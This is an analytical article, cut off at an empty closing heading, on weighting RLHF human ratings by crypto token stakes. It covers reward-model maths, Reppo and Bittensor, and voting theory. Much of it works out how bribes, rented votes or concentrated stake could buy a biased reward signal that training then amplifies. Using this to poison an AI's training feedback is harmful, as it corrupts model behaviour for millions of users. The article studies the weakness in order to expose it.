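# Stake-Weighted Human Ratings as AI Training Feedback, and Whether They Can Be Bought

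## From human ratings to a training reward

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. People mark which of the model's answers they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, every judgment counts equally. A few projects, such as the one Reppo describes in *Stake-Assured Human Feedback*, instead weight each rating in proportion to the number of tokens (tradable units on a blockchain) that the rater locks up. Supporters of these stake-weighted ratings argue that putting money at risk keeps out fake accounts and makes raters careful. The worry is that somebody with enough money could buy the result and so influence the AI's behaviour.

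### Comparing two answers

RLHF usually starts from a prompt and two answers to it. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the method uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks the first, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

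Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The chosen answer can be wrong, as long as it is better than the alternative. Comparisons also work when there is no correct answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. Lambert's *Lecture 8* presents this as the main reason to use preferences.

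Many rating interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no middle point for ties. For training, developers generally keep only which answer won. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 and trained the reward model to produce a wider gap between scores when raters strongly preferred one answer, but dropped this in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The standard dataset therefore holds one equally weighted entry per comparison, mostly from raters recruited by data companies, with no record of how strongly they felt.

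### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a model that developers train on human ratings so that it can score an AI's outputs. It is typically a language model with an extra final layer that produces a single number. To connect those numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

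P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent.

Fitting means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the model's prediction gets worse:

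loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

The finished reward model also scores answers that no rater ever saw, so a single rating can affect many prompts besides its own. Each score is a single number that, as Lambert points out, combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's culture, and nobody can separate them afterward.

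### Training the AI on the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is rejection sampling. The developer has the AI write perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and trains the AI further on the best ones.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI more directly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective, which is to maximise

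average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, original model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. This term stops the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

At the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r). Suppose two answers start equally likely and one scores 0.69 higher. With β = 1, training makes the higher-scoring answer twice as likely as the other. With β = 3 it becomes eight times as likely, and with β = 10 about a thousand times. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way. A small bias that somebody has paid for can grow in the same way.

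### Putting a weight on each rating

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer answer A to answer B, and Carl prefers B. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), Ana and Ben each add −log σ(d) to the loss and Carl adds −log σ(−d). The total is lowest where σ(d) = 2/3, so the fitted model predicts that A wins two times in three, which is the share of raters who chose it. At that point d is log 2, or about 0.69. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising the loss brings the model's predicted preferences as close as possible to the observed distribution of human labels.

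Now give the rating in each comparison i a weight w(i):

weighted loss = −Σ w(i) · log σ(r(chosen, i) − r(rejected, i)).

A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering the rating twice, and a weight of 0 deletes it. Suppose each rater's weight is the number of tokens they have locked up, with 100 for Ana, 100 for Ben and 400 for Carl. The lowest point moves to σ(d) = 200/600 = 1/3, and the gap becomes −0.69. The ratings are the same, but the reward model now scores B higher. Any stake above 200 tokens would have been enough for Carl to cause this reversal. In general, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the weight behind A to the weight behind B. If the AI was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 3, Carl's tokens make the trained AI one eighth as likely to give A as B, instead of eight times as likely.

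Some training pipelines would make the effect stronger. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments first keep only the majority's choice and discard the split. A developer who did this with weighted votes would record the choice of anyone holding 51 percent of the weight as if it were unanimous. When there are more than two answers, the unweighted Bradley-Terry fit ranks them, under ideal conditions, by their Borda score, which is each answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. With weighting, the score reflects the share of tokens behind an answer instead of the share of raters.

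Ratings can also be weighted by their measured effect on the trained model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used the same weighted loss on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a public site where visitors compare AI models' answers. They started with equal weights, trained a reward model, measured its performance on a small trusted set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons, and then raised or lowered each weight according to its effect on that performance. After several rounds, the loss on separate test comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557. They argue that a rating's value should depend on its effect on the trained model rather than on an outside rule of thumb. A stake-weighted scheme uses an outside rule, because it sets the weight from the size of the rater's deposit before anyone has checked whether that rater's judgments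 help.

### Stakes, bribes and rented votes

A rater's voting weight depends on their stake, which is the tokens or money they lock up. The rater gets the stake back later, so its cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere plus any fall in the token's price. Some schemes, including Reppo's, also give more weight for a longer lock. With payment-weighted ratings, the weight depends on how much the rater spends on the rating, and the rater doesn't get that money back. The difference grows with the number of questions, because a rater can vote repeatedly with the same 1,000 staked tokens but can spend 1,000 tokens only once.

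Delegation means keeping one's tokens but lending their voting weight to someone else. The investment firm a16z, for example, delegates voting power to outside participants and lets them vote however they choose. Slashing means taking part of a voter's stake as a penalty. The usual offence is voting against the majority, since a system without an answer key can only check a vote against the other votes.

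In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many people by running many accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A bribe is a payment to a rater on condition that they give a particular rating. In collusion, raters coordinate their ratings for a shared gain, which needs no payment from outside the group. Collusion is also hard to detect because, as Buterin (2020) observes in *Coordination, good and bad*, colluders' visible behavior often looks just like that of people acting independently.

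An attacker who wants to control a stake-weighted vote can bribe raters, rent voting weight or buy the tokens outright, at very different costs. Suppose all the tokens in a scheme are worth 10 million dollars and a corrupted result would lower their price by 5 percent.

A rater who owns 1 percent of the tokens would lose 5,000 dollars if the attack succeeded. If this rater sees only a one-in-ten chance that their vote will decide the outcome, selling it costs 500 dollars in expectation, so a 600-dollar bribe is worth accepting. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, treats this as a tragedy of the commons because the voter bears a small part of the harm and keeps the whole bribe. Ratings without stakes are also open to bribery. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) extends the problem to any voting system in which users generate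 their own keys, even one with identity checks.

An attacker can rent voting weight by borrowing tokens or by paying their owner to delegate the votes. The attacker has no further interest in the tokens once the vote is over, so the 5 percent loss falls on the owner. Buterin, quoted in FXStreet (2021), calls this "unbundling" because the borrower gets voting power without the economic interest, which stays with the lender. A vote market is a service through which people buy or rent voting weight.

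An attacker who owns the stake bears the harm from the attack. Buying 60 percent of the tokens would cost 6 million dollars, or more if the buying drove up the price. The attacker could sell them afterwards at a 5 percent discount, losing 300,000 dollars. Claims that attacking a staked system would be ruinously expensive are often about this kind of purchase.

### The case for stake weighting

The argument for stake weighting depends on four premises. Any one could be false even if the others are true, so the sections below test each separately, mostly on platforms where votes have involved money for years.

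The simplest advantage of stake weighting is that fake accounts add no voting power. With one vote per account, someone with a hundred fake accounts gets a hundred votes. Under stake weighting, someone who splits 1,000 tokens among a hundred accounts gets a hundred votes of weight 10, which still add up to 1,000. This works only if weight is strictly proportional to stake, because any rule that favours small stakes would reward splitting. Trainers have good reason to want this protection. When Driss and colleagues mixed human comparisons with comparisons Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, ordinary unweighted training could produce a worse reward model, especially when the bots' share was large.

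Supporters also hold that raters with money at risk take more care. Tsoukalas and Falk (2018), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, set out the reasoning in a model of a platform that estimates the quality of a product from its users' votes. The platform's estimate is

q = Σ τ(i) · v(i),

where v(i) is user i's vote and τ(i) is that user's share of all tokens. A flat system would use 1/n for each of n users instead. The tokens gain value when the estimate is accurate, so a user with 10 percent of them gains ten times as much from a better estimate as a user with 1 percent, and has that much more reason to spend an hour checking. This is the "skin in the game" argument. Slashing is supposed to add a more direct incentive. For a trainer, though, the extra effort is useful only if it goes into judging the answers, and not into guessing how other people will vote.

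The next claim is that buying enough weight costs more than it returns. The cost of corruption is the least an attacker must spend to change the outcome of a vote, whether by bribing raters or by renting or buying weight. A high token price alone therefore doesn't establish the claim, since bribing or renting may cost less. The return is harder to estimate. It might be a share of the rewards that the scheme pays to raters, winnings from a bet on the result, or the benefit of an AI that recommends the attacker's product to everyone who asks.

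The last premise is that the weighted result tracks the quality a trainer wants. If the question has a checkable answer, this means that people with more at stake are right more often. But many ratings are preference labels, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as judgments on which reasonable people may disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling them produces a score that reflects the rule for combining them, not a neutral "human preference". For two goldfish poems, then, the premise has to be that large token holders have much the same taste as the people who will use the AI. Reppo's documentation claims only that staked competition can find useful signal faster than flat-rate annotation in markets with good task design and credible rules on who may take part, and it denies that concentrated capital automatically reveals truth.

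## Stake-weighted AI ratings in use: Reppo and Bittensor

Reppo and Bittensor both weight ratings by stake. On Reppo, people vote on content that developers might use to train AI. On Bittensor, a far larger network, operators score competing AI systems, largely with automated tests, and the scores determine who earns the network's tokens. Those tests reveal little about human taste, but Bittensor's blockchain has recorded stakes, scores and payments for years, so it is better than Reppo for studying who accumulates voting weight and how they use it.

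### Voting on Reppo

Reppo consists of "datanets", each a market for one kind of training data. Anyone can create one. Reppo's *Datanets* explains that a datanet's owner decides who may publish and vote there, what publishing costs, how participants earn rewards and what content is acceptable. Publishers pay a fee for each submission, which can be text, images, audio, video or the output of AI agents. Reppo intends the fee to make them think about what is worth submitting.

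To vote, a person locks REPPO, the project's token, for a period they choose and receives voting power called veREPPO. Under Reppo's rules as of April 2026, longer locks give disproportionately more voting power. The tokens stay locked until the period ends, but their owner can move the votes to other submissions in each new voting round, or epoch.

Voters can support or oppose a submission. Their voting power falls at a constant rate during the epoch, so early votes count more. If it fell to zero by the end, a voter at the halfway point would need 2,000 veREPPO to match someone who voted with 1,000 at the start. Reppo wants to reward people who form their own view over people who follow the crowd, but the rule also penalizes a rater who spends half the epoch checking a long answer.

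In April 2026, Reppo split newly issued tokens equally between creators whose content received votes and the voters who had backed them. It asked voters to predict which content would receive the most support, rather than to judge which was best. A voter who admired an unusual answer but expected others to dislike it therefore had a reason to vote for something else. A creator who also held tokens had a reason to vote for their own work, since they could then collect both creator and voter rewards. By May, Reppo's rules no longer included the equal split, and rewards now depend on how each datanet's owner sets them up.

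Voting power applies across the whole network. Someone who locked tokens to vote on driving videos could use all of their voting power on one submission in a small datanet for medical advice, if its owner admitted them. How hard it is to dominate a small datanet therefore depends on how much stake other voters use there.

Reppo accepts that stake "does not create expertise where none exists". It relies on the datanet owner for expertise. The owner can restrict voting to specialists, and stake then determines how much each specialist's vote counts. Reppo also says open token markets don't suit every task. These are large concessions, because in a restricted datanet most of the quality control comes from choosing the raters, as it does when a company recruits them.

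Reppo is small. In July 2026, DEX Screener, a site that tracks token trading, listed REPPO's market value at about $2.5 million and showed a trading pool holding about $360,000. Buying half of all the tokens in such a thin market would drive the price far above the quoted one, so the market value is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. But an attacker targeting one datanet needs only more voting power than the other voters use there.

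No developer appears to have published results for a model trained on Reppo's data, and Reppo doesn't name such a model in its account of its network. Its claim to be faster than flat-rate annotation therefore has not been publicly tested. Reppo calls itself "Bittensor for AI training Data" but says the two networks use entirely different mechanisms.

### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor is a network of subnets, each devoted to a task such as language modeling, image generation or protein folding. It pays participants in its token, TAO, and in tokens specific to each subnet. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets with up to 256 participants each. "Miners" perform the task and "validators" score them. Miners receive 41 percent of a subnet's newly issued tokens, validators another 41 percent, and the subnet's owner 18 percent. Other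 token holders can delegate their tokens to a validator, who takes a commission and passes on the rest of their share of the earnings.

The procedure that turns scores into pay is called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formulas. For each miner j, the network first finds a cap, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It cuts any higher score down to the cap and adds up the results, weighted by stake:

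R(j) = Σ S(i) · min(W(i, j), cap(j)),

where S(i) is validator i's share of the stake and W(i, j) is the score that validator i gave to miner j. Each miner's share of the miners' pay is its R(j) divided by the total for all miners.

Suppose Dana holds 45 percent of the stake and gives a miner 0.9, Emil holds 35 percent and gives 0.5, and Fay holds 20 percent and gives 0.4. Dana is the only one who went as high as 0.9, and she has less than half of the stake. Dana and Emil both gave at least 0.5 and together hold 80 percent, so the cap is 0.5. Dana's score counts as 0.5, and the aggregate is

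0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Without the cap it would have been 0.66. Now let the stakes be 55, 30 and 15 percent and leave the scores alone. Dana has more than half by herself, so the cap is whatever she says, and the aggregate is

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.705.

To see how this affects pay, suppose there is one other miner and each validator splits a total score of 1 between the two. The second miner then gets 0.1 from Dana, 0.5 from Emil and 0.6 from Fay.

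| | Stakes of 45, 35 and 20 | Stakes of 55, 30 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for the first miner | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cap for the second miner | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First miner's share of miners' pay | 60% | 88% |
| Dana's share of validators' pay | 34% | 68% |
| Emil's share of validators' pay | 44% | 22% |
| Fay's share of validators' pay | 22% | 9% |

With a majority of the stake, Dana can also keep a miner's score low. Her score of 0.1 becomes the cap for the second miner, so the higher scores from Emil and Fay lose most of their effect. A minority holder can't do this, but can still lower the aggregate, because the cap limits only high scores. If Fay had given the first miner 0 in the original case, the aggregate would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.40.

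The validators' pay in the table depends on bonds, which are claims on the miners' success that each validator builds up in proportion to stake and score. Bittensor's default penalty excludes any part of a score above the cap from the bond calculation. Once the moving average that smooths the bonds has settled, a validator's pay is proportional to their stake times their total score after the caps. With 45 percent of the stake, Dana keeps only 0.6 of her total score of 1 and earns less than her share of the stake. If she makes the same judgment with 55 percent, she keeps the full 1, and Emil and Fay lose pay for disagreeing with her. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Spec 401 Upgrade Removes Friction for New Subnet Builders* reports that a newer version, Yuma3, is now on by default. Yuma3 calculates bonds differently but still uses the stake-weighted cap.

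Bittensor's defense of the system assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, and even then the protection is limited. Participants' earnings add to their stake, so a group that earns more than its share gains voting weight with every round. Bittensor's longer technical account, *Yuma Consensus*, describes simulations of networks with 512 participants, in which honest validators held 60 percent of the stake and a hostile group held the rest and overrated its own miners. When scores varied only because of this bias, the honest side had to produce 60 percent of the useful work to keep its share of the stake. When scores also varied by 40 percent of the average score, it had to produce 73 percent.

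Bittensor concedes that when scoring is highly subjective, a group with 40 percent of the stake that does about 30 percent of the useful work can grow into a majority. A biased score doesn't stand out when honest validators disagree a lot, and Bittensor reports that scores typically vary by 20 to 40 percent in practice. People can honestly disagree about which AI answer is better, so this kind of scheme would probably protect ratings of AI answers less well than scores for a task with a measurable result.

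### Who holds the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the largest study of Bittensor's records. It uses 6.7 million daily records on 121,567 wallets, covering all 64 subnets active at the time, from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. The top 1 percent held less than half in only three subnets. Pay was less concentrated, with the top 1 percent of wallets receiving a median of 24 percent. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held 51 percent of the stake.

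The 90 percent figure somewhat overstates how few people control the scores, because most of the wallets belong to miners, whose own stake gives them no say in the scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held a median of 66 percent of the stake. Some subnets also had more than 10,000 wallets in the data, far more than can take part at once, so the top 1 percent in those subnets was a hundred wallets or more.

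Lui and Sun also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which avoids this difficulty. It adds up the squares of all the shares, so ten equal holders give 0.1 and a single holder gives 1. The median for validators was 0.06, about what 17 equal holders would produce, and nine of those 17 would have a majority. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. One owner can run several validators through separate wallets, so there may be fewer independent judges than wallets.

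Lui and Sun also calculated the correlations between stake, pay and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities increase together in a perfectly linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and pay | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and pay | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

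They conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality. The strong link between stake and pay is expected for validators, since stake is a factor in the formula for their pay. The link is harder to interpret for miners, because their own stake doesn't appear in their pay formula. It probably arises because miners who earn a lot accumulate tokens.

The bigger problem is that Lui and Sun measure performance by agreement. For validators, they use a score of how closely each one matches the stake-weighted median. In the example above, Dana's score would rise from 0.6 to 1 just because she acquired more stake. So the correlation of 0.45 to 0.65 between stake and performance can't show that larger holders judge better. For miners, they use "trust", which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's weighted score that remains after the cap. If every validator gives a miner 0.1, nothing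 exceeds the cap, and the miner has perfect trust but very low pay. The weak link between miners' trust and pay therefore doesn't show that good work goes unrewarded.

Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. They propose capping how much of any one wallet's stake counts. Their concentration figures come from public records and don't depend on the doubtful performance measure. But the data stop the day before Bittensor introduced a separate token for each subnet, and nobody appears to have repeated the full analysis under the new rules.

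More recent figures still point to concentration. In July 2026, Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reported that 5.4 million TAO, worth about $1.03 billion and equal to 48.7 percent of all TAO ever issued, was staked on "root", a general pool that earns a share of all subnets' income. Bittensor said of delegation on root that "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds." To help newcomers, it dropped the rule that a validator must already have stake to register there.

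*State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, was the second-largest validator on root in April 2026. Gaspar suggests that much of the stake on root may belong to exchange customers. They have money at risk, but they delegate the judging to a company they presumably chose for other reasons. Gaspar adds that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders own most of the circulating tokens. Gaspar owns the data service that supplied the staking figures and discloses a financial interest in attention to Bittensor.

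### Copying other validators' scores

A validator can earn money on Bittensor without examining any AI output. Scores are public by default, so the validator can calculate the stake-weighted median of other validators' scores and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says that many large validators used to do this and that the best copiers earned more per staked token than honest validators.

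In the earlier example, with stakes of 45, 35 and 20 percent, the cap is 0.5 for both miners. A newcomer with a tiny stake who submits 0.5 for each keeps the whole score. The newcomer then earns about 11 percent more per token than Fay and 67 percent more than Dana, although both paid for their own testing. If enough validators copy the newcomer, a few remaining honest ones do all the evaluation, while the published record still appears to show broad agreement.

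According to its *Commit Reveal*, Bittensor encrypts validators' scores for one or more scoring cycles of about 360 blocks, or a little over an hour each, so that anyone copying them has only old scores to work from. An earlier version let validators see everyone else's scores before deciding whether to reveal their own, and some could hold back scores that would have cost them money. The current version reveals all scores automatically.

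Hiding scores prevents copying only if the ranking of miners keeps changing. If the ranking is stable, last cycle's scores are accurate enough to copy, and Bittensor admits that "nothing can prevent weight copying." It suggests that subnets demand continuous improvement from miners. For subnets whose scores change only about once a week, it recommends Liquid Alpha, a setting that adjusts how quickly validators build up bonds. Bittensor revised that setting in August (*The V446 Upgrade*, 2026). Copying is easier to prevent when people rate AI answers, because each comparison can use a new pair of answers. If votes stay hidden until the question closes, raters can't copy them, though they can still guess what the majority will say.

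It is unclear how common copying is today. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking company that called the difference in yield between copiers and other validators "negligible". The company credited this to Bittensor's changes and its own product. The article also predicted that hidden scores would become the default for new subnets, but a year later Bittensor's documentation still listed the feature as off unless a subnet's owner enables it.

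Yields don't show whether a validator is good at evaluation or good at predicting the consensus. FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* compared 25 large validators using data up to June 12, 2026, and found that four of them had the best yields on 91 percent of the 128 subnets, with one validator first on 52 percent. The typical winner paid 12 percent more than the median validator. FlowSniper attributes this to the quality of the operators. But a validator could also come first across tasks as different as text generation and protein folding by predicting the consensus very well, and the payment data would look the same.

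FlowSniper Research's later analysis, *Root Reborn*, misreports the 52 percent as the share of stake "held by one validator". The original figure is the share of subnets on which one validator had the best yield. *Root Reborn* also discloses that FlowSniper operates tao.bot, one of the four winners.

### Buying influence over the rules

Validators' scores determine how money is divided within a subnet. A separate rule sets how much each subnet receives, and Bittensor has changed it repeatedly. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on these amounts, with votes weighted by stake, and Gaspar says a far smaller group was effectively in charge. Bittensor then gave each subnet its own token and paid subnets according to the tokens' prices. In November 2025 it switched to a formula based on how much TAO people moved into or out of each subnet.

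Subnets soon found ways to raise their net inflows. Several of the largest, including Chutes and Lium, spent all or most of their revenue on buying their own tokens, which counted as an inflow and could bring in more newly issued TAO. Subnets could also destroy the tokens intended for miners, so miners had nothing to sell. Gaspar reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of miners' rewards in mid-April 2026. In July Bittensor went back to allocating new TAO by token price, this time averaged over a period (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). A subnet can also raise its token's price by buying the token, so the new rule may not end the practice.

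Stake can now buy control of the task itself. Bittensor's July upgrade made subnet ownership contestable. Under the rules Bittensor restated in August, a subnet at least one year old can pass to whoever has the largest time-weighted commitment of the subnet's tokens, if enough eligible tokens take part. The owner defines what miners must do and how validators should test it, so a buyer who wanted particular results could change the test instead of bribing the validators. According to TAO Daily, owners have also been able since April to act as validators on their own subnets from the first day, without first accumulating stake.

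The price of such control can fall quickly. In April 2026 Covenant, an AI lab that ran three of the 15 most valuable subnets, left Bittensor after accusing its co-founder Jacob Steeves of having too much power. Steeves rejected many of the allegations. Gaspar reports that Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and the three subnets' token prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost instantly. An attacker could then have bought a majority stake in the worst-hit subnet for about 40 percent less.

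## Does money give more weight to better judgment?

Even if every rater honestly votes for the answer they think is better, stake weighting could make the ratings worse, because a stake shows only how much money a rater has and is willing to lock up. A trainer would rather know how often the rater is right or, if there is no right answer, how much the choice matters to the rater. Weighted results therefore track quality only if wealthier raters tend to be more accurate or to have stronger preferences.

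### The best weights when there is a right answer

Suppose several raters vote on which of two answers to a coding question is correct, and rater i is right with probability p(i). Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out which voting rule makes the fewest mistakes. If the raters err independently and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, each rater should have the weight

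w(i) = log( p(i) / (1 − p(i)) ),

and the answer with more total weight should win.

A vote for A from someone who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely if A is correct as if B is. The same vote from someone who is right 60 percent of the time is 1.5 times as likely. If both vote for A, the odds in its favor are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so if each person's weight is the logarithm of their ratio, adding up the weights gives the same verdict.

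| Rater's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses gets no weight, and one who is right 40 percent of the time gets a weight of −0.41, because their vote is evidence for the other answer. A stake can't be negative, so no stake-weighted scheme can use that evidence.

If Gina is right 90 percent of the time and Hugo and Iris are each right 60 percent of the time, an equally weighted majority is right 79 percent of the time. This is the chance that Gina and at least one other rater are right (0.9 × 0.84) plus the chance that Gina is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). With stake weights, any rater who holds 60 percent of the stake decides the result alone.

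| Weighting | How often the group is right |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 79% |
| Gina holds 60 percent of the stake | 90% |
| Hugo holds 60 percent of the stake | 60% |

Stake weights help when Gina is rich and do harm when Hugo is. The best rule also lets Gina decide here, since her weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two weights combined. But giving control to the best rater can be a mistake when the others are nearly as good. If the three were right 70, 65 and 65 percent of the time, a simple majority would be right 74 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best rater alone.

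Weights proportional to stake also grow far too fast. Suppose a rater with 100 tokens is right 60 percent of the time. For proportional weights to be correct, a rater with 1,000 tokens would have to be right 98 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 tokens would have to be wrong only about once in 400 quadrillion votes.

### Is stake a good enough guide to accuracy?

Anyone can buy tokens on an open market, and large holders can earn more simply because they already hold more, so a rater's stake doesn't reliably show how accurate their past ratings were. The correlations between stake and performance on Bittensor don't settle whether raters with more stake judge better, because performance in those correlations means agreement with the stake-weighted median.

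Stake could be useful even if it is only a rough guide to judgment. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if independent voters are each right more than half of the time, a large enough majority vote will almost certainly be right. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) extends the analysis to weights that follow competence loosely, with random errors. It concludes that such weights can make almost any electorate reliable, even one that would otherwise be too incompetent. This is probably the best theoretical case for using stake as a proxy, but it requires stake to rise with competence, and random errors cancel out only when many people share the weight. If three people hold most of the tokens, poor judgment by one of them may be enough to make the result wrong.

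Tsoukalas and Falk used their model of product ratings to compare token weights with equal weights when voters are honest. When all voters are equally well informed, equal weights do at least as well, and their advantage grows as holdings become more unequal. They then worked through an example with two voters, one better informed than the other. Token weights did better only when the better-informed voter held between 50 and about 89 percent of the tokens, which is around 40 percent of the possible divisions. Above that range, token weights gave the other voter's opinion too little weight. Averaged over random divisions of the tokens, the excess error was about 0.15 with token weights and 0.10 with equal weights.

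A sophisticated voter who is well informed but has few tokens can make up for the low weight by reporting an extreme score, to bring the average to where it should be. In the model, this restores full accuracy only if every voter exaggerates in this way. Raters who choose between two answers can't exaggerate, and Tsoukalas and Falk say their model suits numerical estimates better than yes-or-no questions.

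In the model, large holders put more effort into judging because they own more tokens, not because they get more votes. They would have the same incentive if the platform counted every vote equally, so a scheme could require raters to own tokens and still give each of them one vote.

### Measuring accuracy instead

A trainer can find accurate raters by testing them on questions with known answers, but this takes many questions. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will usually score between 61 and 79 on a test of 100. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show why short records need care. A rater with three correct answers out of three would get an infinite weight if the trainer put their score straight into the formula. For short records, they analyze a milder weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. They regard the assumption that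 raters answer independently as the only truly restrictive one behind the original formula. For example, ten raters who all consult the same chatbot provide much less information than ten who answer independently.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) applies the idea to AI feedback. After each round, the platform compares every worker's rating with the actual outcome and adjusts the worker's weight for the next round. Under the paper's assumptions, misreporting can only lower a worker's expected weight. The system's total shortfall against its benchmark grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit on its average shortfall per round falls over time. The weights don't depend on money, but the platform must eventually learn which answer was better.

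Some evidence from forecasting suggests that weighting people's forecasts by their track records can produce more accurate predictions than having them bet. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, with polls that ask for probabilities. Over two seasons of a forecasting tournament, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls outperformed the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the weights, because the researchers made several changes at once and team members could collaborate.

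All of this assumes that the raters are trying to find the same correct answer. Nitzan and Paroush limited their result to people with "identical objectives" but different abilities. Choosing between the two goldfish poems has no correct answer, so there is no way to measure a rater's accuracy.

### When the most liked post doesn't win

In *A Puff of Steem*, Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2018) studied stake weighting where tastes differ, using the example of Steemit, a social media site that ranks posts by users' votes and counts each vote in proportion to the user's holdings. In their model, each user likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1 and votes honestly with that strength. The ideal ranking orders posts by how much all users like them in total, counting every user equally.

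They proved that whenever two users have different holdings, some list of posts exists in which the most liked one doesn't finish first. This can happen with only two voters. Suppose Jan holds 3 tokens and Kim holds 1.

| | Jan's liking | Kim's liking | Total liking | Stake-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 |
| Second post | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1 = 2 |

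The second post has more total liking, but the first one wins. Steemit's full formula also scales these scores down, adds a tiny amount for each vote and weakens votes that a user casts in quick succession, but none of this changes the order here.

The same construction works for any two holdings S > s. If the richer voter likes the second post by (S − s)/(2S), that post's weighted score is (S + s)/2, which is less than S even though its total liking is above 1.

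This is a worst-case result, and the harm can be tiny. With holdings of 101 and 100 tokens, the construction gives total likings of 1 and about 1.005. Concentrated holdings allow much larger errors. If one user holds 51 tokens and 49 others hold one each, a post that only the large holder likes beats a post that all the others love. Kiayias and colleagues do not estimate how often such reversals happen, and their simulations used only equal holdings.

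The theorem also depends on its benchmark, which counts people equally. A rule that counts them unequally will sometimes produce a different order. Someone who thinks that large holders have better taste, or that their wishes should count for more, could call the stake-weighted order correct. For a chatbot that millions of people will use, equal counting seems the more natural standard, provided the raters resemble the users.

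Equal holdings don't guarantee a correct ranking either. Each vote on Steemit uses some of a user's voting power, which recovers slowly, and users have seven days to vote on a post. Kiayias and colleagues calculated that with equal holdings the ranking is always correct for up to 70 posts but can fail for longer lists. In a simulation with 300 users and 100 posts, only the first three posts were in the right order.

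### Paying to show that a choice matters

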